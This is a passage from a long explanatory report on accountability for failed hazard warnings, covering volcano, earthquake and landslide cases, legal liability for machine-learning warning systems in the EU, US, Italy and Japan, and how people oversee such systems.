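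Courts have ruled both ways on damages. In November 2023 the same branch ordered the state to pay 2 to 3 million won to each of about 47,000 residents, roughly 100 billion won in total, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pohang Earthquake Compensation Ruling Totaling 100 Billion Won*. If most of the city's 510,000 residents had claimed the same, the total could have passed 1 trillion won. Korea JoongAng Daily's *$1 billion in damages* (2025) put the possible total at up to 1.5 trillion won, nearly half the city's annual budget.

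In May 2025 the appeal court overturned the award. It held that even if the injection had induced the earthquake, the residents had not proved that any official or institution had been negligent, according to Asia Business Daily's *No State Liability for Pohang Earthquake Damages*. The residents' case was still pending before the Supreme Court in October 2026. Etoday, a Korean business newspaper, reported that the mayor had consulted a former Supreme Court justice about how to win it.

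In a separate case brought by an association of fire insurers, a court ruled the other way. It found two state research institutes that had managed and supervised the project jointly liable, and set their share of responsibility at 30%. The judges considered it obvious that the institutes had a duty of safety, though the institutes had argued otherwise. The court also ordered a company, Innogeo, to pay 2.3 billion won, but Innogeo has practically ceased trading and may never pay. Etoday reported in August 2026 that the insurers and both institutes had appealed.

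The Korean courts disagree more about negligence than about causation. To find that small earthquakes should have stopped the project, a court would need a standard for how large an earthquake must be to require stopping, and the Supreme Court's ruling may set one.

### Wayanad and the question of who warned whom

Landslides in the Wayanad district of Kerala, in southern India, killed more than 250 people on 30 July 2024. The next day the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that the central government had been sending Kerala warnings since 23 July, and asked why the state had not moved people out. Kerala's chief minister, Pinarayi Vijayan, rejected this, saying that the weather department had put Wayanad on orange alert, one step below the highest, and had raised it to red only after the landslides. The department had forecast 115 to 204 mm of rain, but 572 mm had fallen in 48 hours.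 He also said that the Geological Survey of India had rated the landslide danger for the day of the landslides as green, its lowest level.

Both accounts can be true. A statewide warning of heavy rain doesn't tell officials which villages to empty, and the Hong Kong figures show how few slopes fail even in an extreme storm. Shah's argument holds only if the messages identified landslides as likely in Wayanad, and Vijayan's holds only if they were too general or too mild to justify an evacuation. The dated messages would settle most of this, because each one gave an area, a level and a time.

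The dispute also shows how a chain of agencies can leave nobody clearly responsible. One office forecast the rain, another rated the slopes, and a third level of government could order people to leave. Each could point to the information it had received.

### Answering without a court

**Nevada.** On 10 December 2025 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, said that the false ShakeAlert message of 4 December put "a spotlight" on the Trump administration's funding cuts and layoffs at federal agencies. The next day Kevin Mullin and four other Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to the director of the US Geological Survey (USGS) to ask what had caused the alert and how the system checked information before sending it to the public. The Interior Department, which oversees the USGS, called the cause "purely technical" and Newsom's remarks "deeply irresponsible".

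The scientists were more forthcoming, and *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reported their preliminary findings that same week. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said a faulty power system at one station had contributed. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab, which helps run ShakeAlert, said the system should have discarded the bad data. She also said this was the first time it had mistakenly sent a warning since it began issuing them in 2019. Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations while they investigated, and the USGS published a fuller account in 2026.

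Neither the governor nor the department offered evidence about a link to funding. A technical cause doesn't rule out a link, since maintenance costs money, but the published findings don't connect the failed power system to a particular funding cut.

**Japan.** After its false magnitude 9.9 warning of October 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency apologised and explained the error in two stages, that evening and a month later. The second statement was more useful to outsiders because the agency admitted a human error and a failed safeguard, and other operators can check their own systems for the same weakness.

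**Sichuan.** The Institute of Care-Life apologised within three hours of its magnitude 7.7 alert on 24 August 2026. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reports that the institute said some deviation was inevitable because software generates the alerts before an earthquake has finished, and promised to investigate the cause. Alerts issued that early do carry some error, but that doesn't explain an estimate three magnitude units too high.

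**Türkiye.** Google's is the only one of the four cases in which people died. The two earthquakes of 6 February 2023 killed more than 55,000. Later that year, after an investigation, Google told the BBC that its alert system had "performed well". BBC reporters, who had set out to show the technology working, spent months in towns across the region looking for someone who had received the loud alarm before the first earthquake. In 2023 they reported that they had found nobody. Google's researchers disclosed the underestimate in *Science* more than two years after the earthquakes.

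Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC that she was frustrated by how long this took. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worried that some countries might rely on Google instead of building their own systems, and called transparency about Google's performance "absolutely critical". Google says its system supplements national ones. That fairly describes its purpose, but the alerts reach 98 countries, many of which have no other warning system. For those two years, their governments had a reassuring statement instead of the failure report they needed.

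The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists three faults that Google says it has corrected. One was that phones vibrated when they received the weaker alerts, which confused the detection of shaking. An outsider could hardly have discovered this fault without Google's data.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who faced claims or questions | Over what | Result so far | When an explanation came |
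|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaari, 2019 | 13 companies, agencies and directors | Exposing people to risk at work | Six convictions stand; owners' company cleared | In court, 2022 to 2025 |
| Ontake, 2014 | The Japanese state and Nagano Prefecture | Alert level left at 1; broken seismometers | Plaintiffs lost in both courts | First judgment, after almost eight years |
| Pohang, 2017 | The state, two institutes, a company and five people | Triggering an earthquake, or failing to prevent it | Acquittals under appeal; damages rulings conflict | Expert panel, 2019 |
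| Wayanad, 2024 | Central and state governments, by each other | Vague, late or ignored warnings | No agreed account | Disputed from the next day |
| Türkiye, 2023 | Google, by journalists and scientists | Magnitude far too low | Algorithm changed | After more than two years |
| Nevada, 2025 | USGS, by members of Congress | Alert with no earthquake | Stations disconnected, changes promised | Within about a week, in part |
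| Sichuan, 2026 | Institute of Care-Life, by the public | Magnitude far too high | Apology | No cause given that day |
| Japan, October 2026 | Japan Meteorological Agency, by the public | Magnitude far too high | Apology and repair | Same evening, then a month later |

Cases went to court when people had died or lost property, while false alarms led to public pressure. Türkiye fits neither pattern, because it was the deadliest event in the table but the pressure for an explanation came mostly from reporters.

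The difference in speed probably depends partly on who can see the error. Millions of people know at once that a loud alarm was false, so the operator has to say something. Someone who receives no alert, or only a quiet one, can't tell whether the system failed, the phone was offline or the warning was never meant to reach that far. Only the operator's logs show a missed alert clearly, and in 2023 only Google had those logs.

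No learned model was at issue in any of these cases. The Whakaari forecasting model was not yet published when the volcano erupted, and GNS Science's own experts made its risk assessments. At Ontake, people wrote the criteria, and staff decided not to act on them. Among the earthquake alerts, only the Sichuan institute's may have involved a learned model. The Decoder reports that Google's detection still uses classic signal-processing rules, although the company is adding AI-driven forecasting models. Ontake is closest to the disputes that a learned model could produce, because the plaintiffs mainly argued that staff had no right to override a numerical criterion.

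## Who would be liable for a warning made by a machine-learning model?

None of the court cases so far involved a machine-learning model, so liability would depend on the general law on public bodies, products and negligence. The agency that issues the warning is the most likely defendant, although some countries make it very hard to sue. In the European Union, families could also sue the model's developer under product liability rules that cover software sold from 9 December 2026. The official who acts on a warning is liable mainly for their own decisions, and the firm that delivers it mainly for its wording.

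A hypothetical eruption shows how each route to liability works. A company sells a volcano observatory a model that estimates the chance of an eruption in the next 48 hours, and the observatory sets it to raise an alarm at 8%. One Friday the model gives 6%, about 30 times the usual figure, and no alarm sounds. The observatory tells the local mayor about the 6% estimate but leaves the alert level unchanged, and the mayor keeps the summit path open. A hiking app that relays the observatory's alarms has received none, so it shows a green tick and the word "safe". On Saturday the volcano erupts and kills four hikers.

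### The developer

In the EU, victims' families might well sue the developer first, because they wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable when a defective product causes death, injury or damage to private property. Software counts as a product, whether it is learned or conventional. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026).

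The company could reply that it had supplied information. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, exclude information from the definition of a product (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, 2024). In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the older product directive, that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A hazard map or a bulletin is probably information in the same sense. A program that calculates a score from live tremor data looks much more like software, but courts have yet to decide how to separate the program from the information it produces.

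A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, which people expect to sound in practically every fire. An honest developer would tell the observatory that an eruption model misses some eruptions, and a court would take that disclosure into account. The disclosure alone wouldn't defeat the claim, because under the recitals a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe just by listing its dangers. But the families couldn't win merely by showing that a better model came out later.

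The developer is not liable if the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence. The defence would be weak if the eruption was a pure steam explosion, because the Whakaari model's developers reported that it had missed one.

The observatory itself could count as the manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service takes on the manufacturer's liability. Retraining the model on new data might qualify if it raised the risk in a way the company had not foreseen. Moving an adjustable threshold from 5% to 8% probably wouldn't, because the company had provided the setting. An agency that builds a model for its own use can also be a manufacturer, and under the recitals, products made for a publicly funded service count as commercial. Researchers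 who release their code free of charge outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds the code into its own product is liable for faults in the code.

The directive compensates for death and injury, which a missed event can cause, but not for purely financial loss, so a hotel that lost a weekend's bookings to a false alarm would have no claim under it. A developer worried only about this directive would set the warning threshold low, and other people would bear the costs of the extra alarms.

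The European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI liability directive, in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The directive would have helped with claims that depend on negligence, which include most claims against agencies. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output or its failure to produce one, such as a missed alarm. But the proposal's recitals excluded cases where the system only advised a person who then made the decision. The mayor made the decision in the invented case, so the directive might not have helped these families.

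### Is hazard warning "high-risk" under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act sets safety requirements but does not provide compensation for victims. It can still affect a claim, because under the product directive courts presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, so the families would want the eruption model to count as high-risk. Alarms that only follow rules people wrote generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

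Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and two of them are close to hazard warning. One is the dispatch of emergency services. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, excludes disaster forecasting from this category, including systems that look for signs of a disaster before anyone has called for help. A wildfire system does fall within the category if it also sends out crews or recommends where to station them.

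The other category is safety components of critical infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions for this category. The provider must intend the system as a safety component, the system must help to run roads, digital infrastructure or a utility (electricity, gas, heating or water), and its user must be an organisation that the government has designated as critical. The eruption model doesn't meet the second condition because a warning to the public doesn't run infrastructure.

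Models that protect a road or a gas network are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples count a system that links water levels to lock management as high-risk, but not one that warns a power grid's control room of a likely outage. An engineer could struggle to distinguish a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns, which the examples count as high-risk, from one that detects such anomalies for an operator to check, which they do not.

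| Use of a learned model | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Publishes a forecast of eruptions or landslides | Not high-risk |
| Recommends where to send rescue crews | High-risk |
| Warns a gas or power control room, where staff decide what to do | Probably not high-risk |
| Closes a road below a moving slope by changing the traffic signals | High-risk if the operator is a designated critical entity |
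| Stops trains when an earthquake begins | Depends on railway law, since Annex III doesn't list railways |

The classification may change, because the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May for consultation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft's general principle, having a person in the loop doesn't change the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for. The control-room example fits poorly with that principle, because there the Commission relied partly on the fact that the system doesn't act by itself.

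Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Those people must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The duties increase with the risk and the system's autonomy.

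None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It left Article 14 unchanged. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

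Oddly, the Act classes a model that chooses which ambulance to send as high-risk, but probably not one whose score determines whether hikers climb a volcano. If the volcano model isn't high-risk, the observatory would have no duty under Article 14, and the families couldn't use a breach of the Act's high-risk rules to trigger the presumption of a defect.

### The agency and its officials

Suing the observatory means suing the state, or a body close to it. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, with exceptions. The most important one here is the discretionary function exception, which protects choices that involve judgement even when officials abuse their discretion. Courts apply a two-step test from *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988):

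1. Did the employee have a choice? If a law, regulation or agency policy prescribed a specific action and the employee didn't follow it, the exception gives no protection.
2. Was the choice of a kind that can rest on public policy, such as weighing safety against cost? If so, the government can't be sued over it.

If the invented observatory were a federal agency, its choice of an 8% threshold would almost certainly pass both steps, because choosing it means weighing missed eruptions against unnecessary closures. If a binding rule had required staff to raise the alert level at 5%, and they left it unchanged at 6%, the protection would disappear. Writing a threshold into a strict rule therefore exposes the staff who have to apply it, even though the people who chose it remain protected. The 2018 early-warning law that Rowan describes leaves most choices about algorithms and thresholds to the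 US Geological Survey.

Courts have ruled differently on failures of warning equipment. In 1955 the Supreme Court held that the government could be liable for carelessly letting a lighthouse lamp go out, since mariners relied on the light. In 1986 a federal appeals court rejected claims by the families of fishermen who had died in a storm while a government weather buoy was giving faulty data, because it treated the buoy's upkeep as a matter of government discretion. In a lawsuit over faulty seismometers, the plaintiff would cite the lighthouse case and the government would cite the buoy case. Individual federal employees usually cannot be sued personally, because the government takes their place as defendant when they were acting within their job.

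Italy has no such broad exception. Article 28 of its constitution makes the state liable alongside officials who violate people's rights, and the families would have to prove fault and causation under the civil code. Judges reduce compensation when victims were careless, as one did for victims at L'Aquila. An official can be held personally liable in a civil claim only for intent or gross negligence, but can be convicted of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. The mayor in the invented case is more exposed than the observatory's scientists, since Italian mayors are the local civil protection authorities and this one knew about the 6%. After L'Aquila, an official who passes on an accurate number is in a much better legal position than one who tells hikers not to worry.

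In Japan, the State Redress Act of 1947 makes the state or a local government pay when an official unlawfully causes harm, whether intentionally or negligently. Victims can't recover damages from the official, but the government can reclaim the money from an official who was grossly negligent. Under the Tokyo High Court's standard in the Ontake case, an alert level is unlawful only if it is markedly unreasonable. That would make these families' claim very difficult, because staff who had followed a well-tested model that stayed below its threshold could hardly be called markedly unreasonable. The claim would be easier if staff had ignored their own model's alarm without recording a reason.

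### The firm that delivers the warning

The hiking app's mistake was to say "safe" when the observatory had simply raised no alarm. Under EU law, the families could argue that the app, as software, was defective because it presented the lack of an alarm as safety. Firms that only carry messages have more protection. The recitals of the EU directive exclude internet access from the services a manufacturer is liable for, and a US law of 2006 protects mobile carriers that take part in the government's emergency alert system from claims over alerts they fail to transmit.

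Some countries also restrict who may warn at all. Japanese Law Translation's *Meteorological Service Act* (1952) shows how Japan divides the work:

- Only the Japan Meteorological Agency may issue warnings, which the Act defines as forecasts made to warn of a possible serious disaster. The government can make exceptions by order.
- Anyone else who wants to forecast shaking, eruptions or landslides needs a licence from the agency's director-general. For earthquake shaking and volcanic activity, the applicant's method must meet technical standards set by the ministry.
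- A licensed firm may give forecasts of eruptions or landslides only to customers to whom it has explained the points to watch for in using them, and it must keep the forecasts from reaching anyone else.

A start-up with a licensed eruption model could therefore sell forecasts to a tour company in Japan, after explaining how often the model fails, but couldn't put them in a public app. The hiking app in the example might also need a licence, because "safe" amounts to a forecast. The agency can order a licensee to improve its methods, suspend its service or revoke its licence. Recent amendments let the agency publicly name unlicensed providers (Weathernews, 2026) and revised the rules for foreign providers (Japan Weather Association, *Weather Forecast Data for Business in Japan*, 2026). Foreign applicants must have a representative or agent in Japan whom the authorities can hold to account.

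The licence prevents competing alarms and makes clear who is responsible, but it also leaves the public dependent on one agency. When the agency's software failed in October 2026, no other body could lawfully have issued a public warning, unless the government had made an exception.

China's earthquake law of 2008 reserves public earthquake predictions for the government. Early warnings aren't predictions, so other rules apply to the private networks that send them. Some provinces, including Fujian, have reserved public early warnings for their earthquake agencies. In practice, a private network in Chengdu was still sending alerts to large numbers of users in August 2026, when it issued its false magnitude 7.7 alert. A user who wanted compensation for an injury in the panic would first have to establish whether the network was entitled to send the alert and which authority supervised it.

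Google describes its alerts as a supplement to national systems. A European court would take this into account in deciding whether the service was defective, because it affects what people can reasonably expect. The description wouldn't exclude liability, since the directive bars manufacturers from limiting their liability to injured people by contract. Offering the alerts free wouldn't exclude it either, because the directive covers products supplied free in the course of business. Google's position would be weakest in a country with no public warning system for the alerts to supplement, although most such countries are outside the EU.

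### What the families would have to prove

The developer's best argument is that a 6% forecast isn't wrong just because an eruption followed. If the model gave 6% on 50 occasions and its probabilities were accurate, an eruption would follow about three times. One eruption is still some evidence of a defect. We can calculate the chance of a defect after a miss with the same formula as the chance that an alarm is right, replacing eruptions with defective models and alarms with misses.

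Suppose one model in ten is defective, and that defective models miss 60% of eruptions while sound ones miss 14%. A single miss then raises the chance that a model is defective from 10% to 32%, so it is still more likely to be sound. A second, independent miss would raise the chance to 67%, but at most volcanoes that miss could take decades to occur. Under the directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and normally loses the right to compensation ten years after the product went on the market.

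The families would therefore need evidence about the model itself. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the test results, the training data and every score the model has produced. These could show that the developer had trained the model on the data used to test it, or that the scores had been too low for years. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court also presumes a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the families show that a defect is likely. The recitals list machine learning as one source of such complexity. The developer can rebut either presumption, but this is much harder without good records, so a careful developer has a reason to keep every score.

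The alarm threshold may be easier to challenge in court than the model, because someone chose it. Setting it at 8% means accepting that some eruptions will follow forecasts of 6% or 7%, which would not trigger the alarm. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand formulated in 1947, American courts can find it negligent to skip a precaution that the cost-loss rule would justify.

Suppose that closing the path for two days costs €20,000 and that hikers are on it a quarter of the time. Four deaths valued at €5 million each make a loss of €20 million, so at 6% the expected loss is

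0.06 × 0.25 × €20 million = €300,000

That is 15 times the cost of closing the path. On these figures, the mayor should have closed it at any probability above 0.4%, and an 8% alarm threshold was far too high for this purpose. The families could argue this even if they accepted that the model was perfectly accurate. The observatory could answer that it had designed the alarm for evacuating a town, which costs far more, and that the mayor had the 6% figure anyway. In the United States, the discretionary function exception would probably prevent a court from examining a federal agency's threshold in this way.

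Finally, the families must prove causation by showing that an alarm would have saved the hikers. If there is a 70% chance that the mayor would have closed the path after an alarm, and a 70% chance that the hikers would then have obeyed, the chance of both is 49%. That is just below the "more likely than not" standard used in American and Italian civil courts. If the chances were 90% and 80%, the combined chance would be 72%. Japanese courts require a high degree of probability, so even 72% might not be enough there.

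The reliability of these figures depends on the evidence behind them. The mayor's past decisions show how the mayor responds to alarms, and the hikers' messages might show whether they had checked the app that morning. The second question, whether the hikers would have stayed off the path, would be much easier to answer if the path were closed by a locked gate rather than by a text message, because few people climb over a gate. The EU directive again helps the claimants, because courts presume causation when the damage is of a kind typical of the defect, as deaths in an eruption are when an eruption alarm fails to sound. The developer could still rebut the presumption by showing that the mayor had kept the path open through earlier alarms.

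## What can a human overseer do before and after a warning?

Nobody can approve an earthquake alert in the seconds available, so people oversee earthquake systems by choosing the settings and testing the software beforehand, then cancelling mistaken alerts and reviewing them afterwards. At a volcano or on a rain-soaked hillside there are hours or days, so a person can decide whether to warn, though it is difficult to do so in time and without simply copying the model.

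### Settings for a decision that takes seconds

Whoever sets a low alert threshold for machines also has to control where the alerts go. The Japan Meteorological Agency sends its lower-grade alerts, called forecasts, even when only one station has detected anything, so that factories can stop machines quickly. Factories can tolerate more false alarms than the public can. On 1 August 2016, the power supply failed at a station in Futtsu, near Tokyo, and the software forecast a magnitude 9.1 earthquake with shaking of intensity 7, the top of the scale. According to the agency's later account, phone apps passed the forecast on to the public, and it disrupted some trains. A survey had already found that over 40% of people in the Tokyo area received these forecasts in some way.

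The agency responded by discarding readings too large for any earthquake and capping the magnitude at the largest that seismologists consider possible. It also kept 15 stations with the same kind of power supply out of use until the changes were ready. But ten years later the system sent out a magnitude of 9.9, so either the cap was at least that high or it didn't apply to that calculation.

Overseers can also require several stations or methods to agree. This helps only if they fail independently, as the shared fault in Nevada showed, and comparing them adds a step that can go wrong. Until 2023 Japan used several methods at once to locate an earthquake, and the software had to determine whether their results described the same one. When it got this wrong, it predicted far too much shaking. The agency announced that from 26 September 2023 it would use a single improved method. That removed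 this source of error, but also the chance to check one method against another.

### Testing every update

Public warnings are rare, so a fault introduced by a software update can stay hidden for a long time. In October 2016 a Japanese warning covering five prefectures went out without the name of the epicentre. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *10月16日16時37分頃の宮城県沖を震源とする地震に関する緊急地震速報について* (2016) traces the omission to software that staff had changed 20 days earlier.

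The fault behind the October 2026 alert was more serious. After the false warning of July 2020, the agency decided to calculate magnitude only from stations within 700 km of the source. It planned several weeks of testing, and the rule took effect on 7 September 2020. A later update disabled it. Akinai reports that on the evening of the 2026 alert, staff got the rule working again, replayed the day's earthquake and confirmed that no warning would go out. If they had replayed the 2020 earthquake after every update, they would probably have found the fault before it caused the 2026 alert.

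An operator can keep a collection of past failures and run all of them through each new version of the warning software. An engineer who changes one line of conventional code can often tell which alerts it will affect, but retraining a learned model can change every parameter, so staff also need to replay records from ordinary days.

Safeguards need testing too, since they can cause errors themselves. In August 2025 an earthquake of magnitude 4.6 off central Japan briefly appeared as a 6.4. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025), velocity sensors at two seabed stations had gone beyond their permitted range. The software was designed to respond by holding each station's last readings constant for a few seconds, including the acceleration. It then calculated how far the ground had moved from that acceleration. A constant acceleration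 *a* held for *t* seconds gives a displacement of

*d* = ½*at*²

so even 1 cm/s² held for four seconds becomes 8 cm, far more than an earthquake of that size would produce at most stations, unless later filtering removes it. The agency stopped using the two stations that day, corrected the range and brought them back a week later.

### Cancelling an alert

Japan's warning agency cancelled its October 2026 earthquake warning after eight minutes. According to Akinai, the agency normally cancels a warning only when the software has mistaken something else, such as lightning, for an earthquake. If the earthquake is real but the shaking is weaker than predicted, the warning stands. The October earthquake was real, so under this rule the agency might have left the warning in place, but it cancelled because the predicted shaking was so wrong.

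An overseer has good reason to be slower to cancel a warning than to issue one. Staying under a desk for a few more minutes does little harm, but a mistaken all-clear could send someone back under a ceiling that is about to fall. Checking a warning also takes time. S waves travelling at 3.5 km per second need almost five minutes to cover 1,000 km, so when the supposed source is that far away, a lack of shaking in the first minutes doesn't show that the warning was false.

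The cancellation reached phones in the same form as the warning. 김 (2026), in *열도 붕괴 수준" 日 '9.9 초대형 강진' 경보에 '혼비백산'…8분만에 취소*, quotes people online asking the agency not to sound an alarm when it cancels. The second alarm was annoying but probably right, because X, the social network, briefly stopped showing posts and Yahoo's search was unreachable, so many people had no easy way to check.

Railways and factories need a cancellation that their computers can read. In the 2016 case the agency sent none, which contributed to the trouble on the railways. Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) reports that trains were also temporarily disrupted in 2026, despite the cancellation. Even after a cancellation, a railway has to decide when it is safe to restart, and a person can make that decision because the trains have already stopped.

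### Reviewing afterwards

The agency also publishes a yearly review that lists missed and excessive warnings with their causes. The review covering 2020 and early 2021 includes three earthquakes that each reached the warning level at only one station, where the software had predicted shaking one step weaker. None of those stations could supply data to PLUM, the method that predicts shaking from shaking already measured nearby. An overseer would therefore consider adding stations to PLUM before lowering the threshold, because a lower threshold would produce more alerts everywhere.

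Small errors are worth reviewing as carefully as large ones. Distant earthquakes set off both the false alert of June 2026 and the October failure. The mechanisms differed, so fixing the June fault might not have prevented the October failure, but the June alert was still a reason to test every part of the software that handles distant earthquakes, including the 700 km rule.

### Volcanoes: is a panel too slow?

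The developers of the Whakaari model argued in *A new volcano alert system on New Zealand's White Island* (World Economic Forum, 2020) that New Zealand's alert levels change too slowly because they depend on consensus. They wrote that all past eruptions at Whakaari had happened at Level 1 or 2 and that scientists raised the level only afterwards. This is partly a matter of definition, since Level 2 is the highest level for a volcano that isn't erupting. Scientists had also raised the level to 2 three weeks before the 2019 eruption.

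A stronger criticism is that a panel may not meet in time. If it meets once a week, on a schedule unrelated to the volcano's activity, there is about a 10% chance (16 ÷ 168) that a meeting falls within the 16 hours between the 2019 burst of tremor and the eruption. Daily meetings would raise the chance to 67%. Dempsey and colleagues also found the panel's reasoning hard to reconstruct. After three steam-driven eruptions with similar monitoring data, the alert level went from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4.

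Experts on a panel can notice something that a model has never seen. Dempsey and colleagues accept this, and their results include an example. On 8 October 2013, Whakaari erupted after a day of unusually strong tremor. The pattern didn't resemble the build-ups to other eruptions closely enough for the model to raise an alarm, but the researchers thought it would probably have worried a person. Experts have this advantage only when the unusual signal is visible. Before the April 2016 eruption, gas and temperatures were normal or only slightly raised, so the experts had little more to go on than the model did.

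A sensible arrangement is to use the model to alert the experts. At a threshold of 0.8, the 2020 model would have raised 58 alarms in nine years, about one every eight weeks. A duty volcanologist could check each alarm and discard any caused by a distant earthquake. The panel would then meet when something had changed instead of on a fixed day. Officials would decide about access, which would keep advice separate from decisions, as the L'Aquila rulings did.

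To catch uncertain cases, Thorossian proposes running several models and sending a case to an analyst when they disagree strongly. That wouldn't work for the Whakaari model's 100 trees. If a share *s* of them votes yes, the variance of the votes is *s*(1 − *s*), which depends only on the score, so the disagreement gives the analyst no new information. An unfamiliar signal can also leave nearly all the trees voting no, so the model can miss an eruption while its trees almost all agree. A better trigger would compare the incoming data with the training data and call an analyst when they differ.

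### Structured expert elicitation

Structured elicitation is a way to get probabilities from a panel of experts without letting the most senior or most confident member decide. A coordinator first words the question so that the answer can later be checked against what happened, for example whether an explosion will throw rocks beyond the crater in the next four weeks. Each expert answers alone. In many versions, the experts then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss the evidence and answer again. The coordinator combines the final answers by a rule chosen in advance.

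The simplest rule is to average them. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised another, which volcanologists have used on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the coordinator already knows. For each one they give a low value, a middle value and a high value, such that the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time and above the high value 5% of the time. With *N* questions, *sᵢ* the share of true answers that fell in each of the four resulting ranges and *pᵢ* the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), the coordinator calculates

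2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ*)

and finds the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the expert's calibration score. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the ranges were, so vague answers don't earn much.

In an invented example, three experts each answer 20 test questions by giving a range and a middle estimate. The first has one true answer below the range, one above it, and nine inside it on each side of the middle estimate, and scores 1. The second has three below, three above and seven on each side of the middle, and scores about 0.10. The third has five in each of these four groups, scores about 0.0001 and hardly counts. If the first two experts have equally narrow ranges and put the chance of an eruption at 4% and 15%, the weighted result is about 5%, while a plain average gives 9.5%.

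Test questions measure how well experts know their own limits, but a volcanologist can be well calibrated on past gas measurements and still be wrong about the next eruption. Checking experts' eruption forecasts directly is hard because there are few eruptions to compare them with, which also makes models hard to test.

The coordinator also has to decide what to publish. New Zealand's estimate of 8% to 14% for Whakaari in December 2019 covered the 50th to 84th percentiles of the panel's answers, according to Dempsey and colleagues, so half the answers were at or below 8%. With the invented costs used earlier for a tour company, a trip stops being worthwhile when the four-week chance exceeds 0.013% × 672 ÷ 1.5, or about 6%. Some of the panel may have been below that line and others above it, but the published range couldn't show this.

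### Duty officers and landslides

A person usually makes the final decision on regional landslide warnings. In Norway, forecasters on rotating duty start with maps from a computer model that combines water in the ground with rain and melting snow. They compare these maps with weather forecasts, river and rain gauges and reports of recent slides, then choose one of four warning levels for each area. They can also add information that the maps lack, such as a blocked culvert, a new road cut, or a gauge showing much more rain than the forecast. Forecasters have time to do this during hours of steady rain, but may not in a sudden cloudburst.

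Some developers of warning systems for single slopes want a model, rather than a person, to check the alarms. *Reducing False Alarms in Small-Scale Slope Early Warning Systems* describes a filter for crackmeter alarms in Fujian that would replace the staff who judged them by hand. Nobody would then see a genuine alarm that the filter wrongly suppressed.

Random checks of the suppressed alarms would hardly help. If three alarms in 10,000 are genuine and the filter suppresses 6.5% of those, it hides one genuine alarm for about every 50,000 alarms the sensors raise. Staff who checked a random 1% of suppressed alarms would find one for about every five million raised. They would do better to check the suppressed alarms with the highest scores, and to look up every alarm at a site after a slide. The developers have discussed lowering the threshold to 0.4, or having five versions of the model vote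 and passing an alarm on if any one votes yes. One referee noted that the developers had not tested the voting scheme, although they already had the five versions. The other pointed out that engineers judge a slope by trends and rates of movement as well as by whether it has crossed a limit.

### Automation bias

Most experiments measuring automation bias come from other fields, especially aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually pointed out important events but sometimes missed one. These students noticed only about 60% of the events the aid missed, while students with no aid noticed nearly all of the same events. Professional pilots made similar errors in another simulator study.

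Hazard monitoring probably worsens automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, because an officer may watch a model stay correctly quiet for years before it misses anything. Officers can just as easily make the opposite error and dismiss true alarms. If one alarm in 12 precedes an eruption, an officer who dismisses every alarm is right 11 times out of 12 but prevents no harm. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for awareness of automation bias in high-risk systems, but awareness alone isn't enough for an officer to know which alarm to doubt.

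Working practices can help a human overseer. For example, an officer can write down an estimate before looking at the model's. Airports insert false images of weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. An observatory could test its staff in the same way with recordings of the activity before past eruptions, if it made sure nobody outside the room could mistake the exercise for a real alarm.

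### People and models together

Weather forecasting has the longest record of people working with models, and it offers some support for keeping people involved. Baars and Mass (2005) compared temperature and rain forecasts by the US National Weather Service with statistically corrected computer models. An average of several corrected models matched or beat the human forecasters at most places. The forecasters did best relative to the models on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal, which fits the claim that experts are most useful in unusual conditions. However, volcanologists rarely get the daily feedback on their forecasts that weather forecasters do.

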